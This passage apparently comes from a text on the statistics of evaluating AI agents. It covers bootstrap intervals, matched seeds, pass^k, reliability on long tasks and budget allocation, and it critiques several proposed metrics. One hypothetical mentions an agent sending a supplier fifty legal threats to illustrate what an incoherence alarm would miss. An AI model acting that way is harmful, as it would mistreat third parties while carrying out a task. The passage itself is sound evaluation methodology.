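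D'Oro and colleagues checked the method with 200 simulated experiments in which they knew the true score. When they redrew only the runs, the 95% interval contained the true score in 17% of the experiments. Redrawing the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and redrawing the scenarios too raised it to 95%. These percentages depend on how much the simulated scenarios differ. In another simulation, with more uniform scenarios, the intervals from redrawing all three always contained the true score, so they were wider than necessary.

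D'Oro and colleagues chose the apps deliberately and treat them as fixed, so the procedure never resamples them. The interval therefore applies only to those 15 apps. An estimate of how an agent would do with phone apps in general would be more uncertain.

### What matched seeds add to a comparison

Matched seeds, which can also protect against memorisation if they stay secret, make comparisons more precise by giving both agents the same luck. Suppose each agent's yearly profit in the shop varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $3,000. The difference between one run of each agent then has a standard deviation of:

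$3,000 × √(2 × (1 − r))

Here r is the correlation between the two agents' profits across the shared seeds. If the agents usually do well on the same seeds, r is close to 1 and most of the luck cancels out. The table shows the standard error, or typical error from chance, in the average difference over 20 pairs of runs.

| Correlation | Standard error of the average difference |
|---|---|
| 0 (unmatched seeds) | $949 |
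| 0.3 | $794 |
| 0.9 | $300 |

A true advantage of $1,000 would be easy to distinguish from chance with matched seeds and a correlation of 0.9, but with unmatched seeds it would be about the size of the typical error.

The correlation usually falls as the runs go on. Both agents meet the same customers on 1 January, but if one runs out of tea in March, different customers return to each shop in April. The simulator may then use the same random number to decide whether a customer buys soap in one shop and whether a delivery is late in the other. Using a separate random number generator for each part of the simulator, as CEO-Bench does, slows the fall in correlation but can't remove the randomness in the models' own choices.

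Testers can measure the correlation from the results to see whether the matching helped. Even if the correlation is only 0.3, matching lowers the error a little, and it usually takes no additional work in a simulator.

### Succeeding every time

Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, measures an agent's consistency. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, independently of the others, then:

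pass^3 = 0.7³ = 0.343

If an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it succeeds on three out of three only 34% of the time. This probability is called pass^3. To estimate it from ten runs with seven successes, a tester can count the ways to choose three of the ten runs. There are 120, and 35 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 29%. Cubing the observed 70% would give 34%, but this method tends to overestimate pass^3 when there are few runs.

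As with pass@k, a benchmark's average success rate isn't enough to calculate its pass^k, because tasks differ in difficulty. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. They tested 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with one model missing from one harness. They ran each combination three times on every task, for a total of 53,100 runs.

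On average, a single attempt succeeded 44.4% of the time. At least one of three attempts succeeded in 61.2% of cases, and all three succeeded in 28.2%. The table compares the best model, GPT-6 Astra, with a hypothetical agent that has a 62.5% chance of success on every task.

| Result of three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Some succeed | 26.3% | 70.3% |
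| None succeed | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Astra's three attempts had the same result in about three quarters of cases, twice as often as its 62.5% average would suggest. That average therefore reflects which tasks Astra can do more than luck on each attempt.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the grading. A model judge graded 90 of the tasks, and when Koc and colleagues had it repeatedly grade 40 unchanged pieces of work, six received both a pass and a fail. Such errors can lower pass^3 even if the agent does equally good work each time. The grading rules also affect how reliable an agent appears. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs but passed only 152, mostly because they had not named the files that supported the choice. A user who needed only the right restaurant would consider these agents far more reliable.

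The three leading models scored 62.5%, 61.9% and 61.4%. Each score comes from 4,500 runs on only 100 tasks. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points either way. But a rough calculation from Astra's three published rates suggests that its chance of success varied between tasks and settings with a standard deviation of 38 points. If most of this variation comes from the tasks, the margin of error for everyday tasks in general is about seven points either way.

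Comparisons between models are more precise than that, because all the models attempted the same tasks. Koc and colleagues therefore resample the tasks for both models together when comparing them. For example, the share of runs that broke a safety requirement was 11.1 percentage points higher for Gemini 4 Carbon than for Astra, with an interval of 6.4 to 16.1, which is a clear difference. The 1.1-point gap between the three leaders is best treated as a tie.

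### Reliability on longer tasks

A measure like pass^k may change as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tests ten open models on 396 tasks, with three runs per task in each of two harnesses. The tasks involve software, web research and documents, and take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. The paper proposes four measures.

The reliability decay curve shows how pass^k falls with task length. Khanal and colleagues plot single-attempt success instead, so their curves show how often agents succeed on longer tasks but not how consistently. The table gives results for four of the models and the average of all ten.

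| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Average of ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Scores on short tasks were a poor predictor of scores on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks but fourth on the longest. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks but were 20 points apart on the longest.

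Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if every step carried the same risk, but this conclusion depends on how one measures task length. For Qwen3 30B, they assume that tasks of 30 minutes to two hours are four times as long as the shortest ones, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, against an actual 22.2%. Measured by human time, those tasks could easily be 20 times as long, which would lower the prediction to 0.4%. The model would then have done far better than predicted, much as METR's agents do on long tasks.

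The graceful degradation score gives partial credit. In a task about a slow database query, for example, finding the cause earns 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks. Some document tasks that take a person almost an hour take an agent only four to eight tool calls.

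The variance amplification factor is the variance of success on longer tasks divided by the variance on shorter ones. It was between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four best models and 0.26 for the weakest. Khanal and colleagues call a high value a sign of capability and advise choosing models that combine it with high success on long tasks. This advice is doubtful because the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and is largest when p is 50%. As tasks got longer, DeepSeek V3's variance rose because its success rate fell towards 50%, from 93.3% to 83.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B's variance shrank because its rate fell further below 50%, from 18.2% to 4.9%. A model that stayed at 93% would be a better choice than DeepSeek V3 but would have a factor of only 1.

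The meltdown onset point is supposed to detect when an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent. A program looks at the last five tool calls and calculates their entropy, which measures how varied they are:

entropy = −Σ q × log₂ q

Here q is each tool's share of the five calls. Five calls to the same tool give an entropy of 0, and five different tools give 2.32 bits. The alarm goes off when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier. With five calls, the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits only if the agent has used at least four different tools.

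On tasks of over two hours, the alarm went off in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, while most weaker models never triggered it. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control. But the alarm would also go off for an agent that lists a folder, reads a file, searches the web, writes a report and runs a check, which may be sensible work. It would miss an agent that sends the same supplier fifty legal threats, because that agent keeps using one tool. Until someone compares the alarm with people's reading of the logs, it is better evidence of varied tool use than of incoherence.

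### Dividing a fixed budget

Repeating short tasks is cheap. At Koc and colleagues' estimate of $1.10 per attempt, Astra's 4,500 attempts cost about $5,000 in tokens, as much as five App Store experiments. As Pilditch and colleagues point out, testers can usually afford only a few long runs, so chance and the choice of task can skew the scores.

Suppose a tester has $12,000 to estimate how often an agent succeeds in one-week versions of the shop. Writing and checking a new scenario costs $300, and each run costs $100. The average success rate is about 50%, and the rates for individual scenarios have a standard deviation of 25 points, roughly what D'Oro and colleagues assume for scenarios within an app. With m scenarios and k runs of each, the standard error is:

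√(0.0625/m + 0.1875/(m × k))

The first term comes from differences between scenarios (0.25² = 0.0625), and only adding scenarios reduces it. The second comes from variation in the agent's results within a scenario, and adding either scenarios or runs per scenario reduces it.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 7.9 points |
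| 5 | 15 | 75 | 8.2 points |
| 12 | 8 | 96 | 9.9 points |
| 117 | 1 | 117 | 25.3 points |

Three runs per scenario is the best choice in this table, and the last row is by far the worst although it has the most runs. The best number of runs per scenario depends on what scenarios and runs cost. If the tester already has plenty of scenarios and pays only for runs, 120 scenarios with one run each would reduce the error to 4.6 points. But single runs can't show whether the agent is consistent, so a tester who wants to report pass^3 needs at least three per scenario.

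Now suppose a full simulated year costs $1,000 per run. The same budget pays for nine scenarios with one run each, and the error rises to about 17 points. The week-long runs give a more precise estimate, but no number of them can show whether the shop would run out of cash months later, which matters if the owner wants to leave the agent in charge for a year.

A tester could instead spend $6,500 on one full-year run in each of five scenarios and read the logs. A problem that affects 30% of runs has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in five, while one that affects 5% has only a 23% chance. If several shops get into trouble during a price war, the remaining $5,500 pays for 55 week-long runs from states saved just before the price war, 11 from each shop. These would give a fairly good estimate of how often the agent gets through a price war in those five shops, but the tester would still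 have only five examples from which to judge how it would do in other shops.

To compare two agents, the tester should give both the same scenarios, even though this halves the number of runs for each. If the question is only whether an agent can do the task, a few long runs with generous limits are a better use of the money, and the tester can stop at the first success after checking the logs to confirm it. A tester who stops there shouldn't report a success rate in the usual way, because the series will always end on a success.
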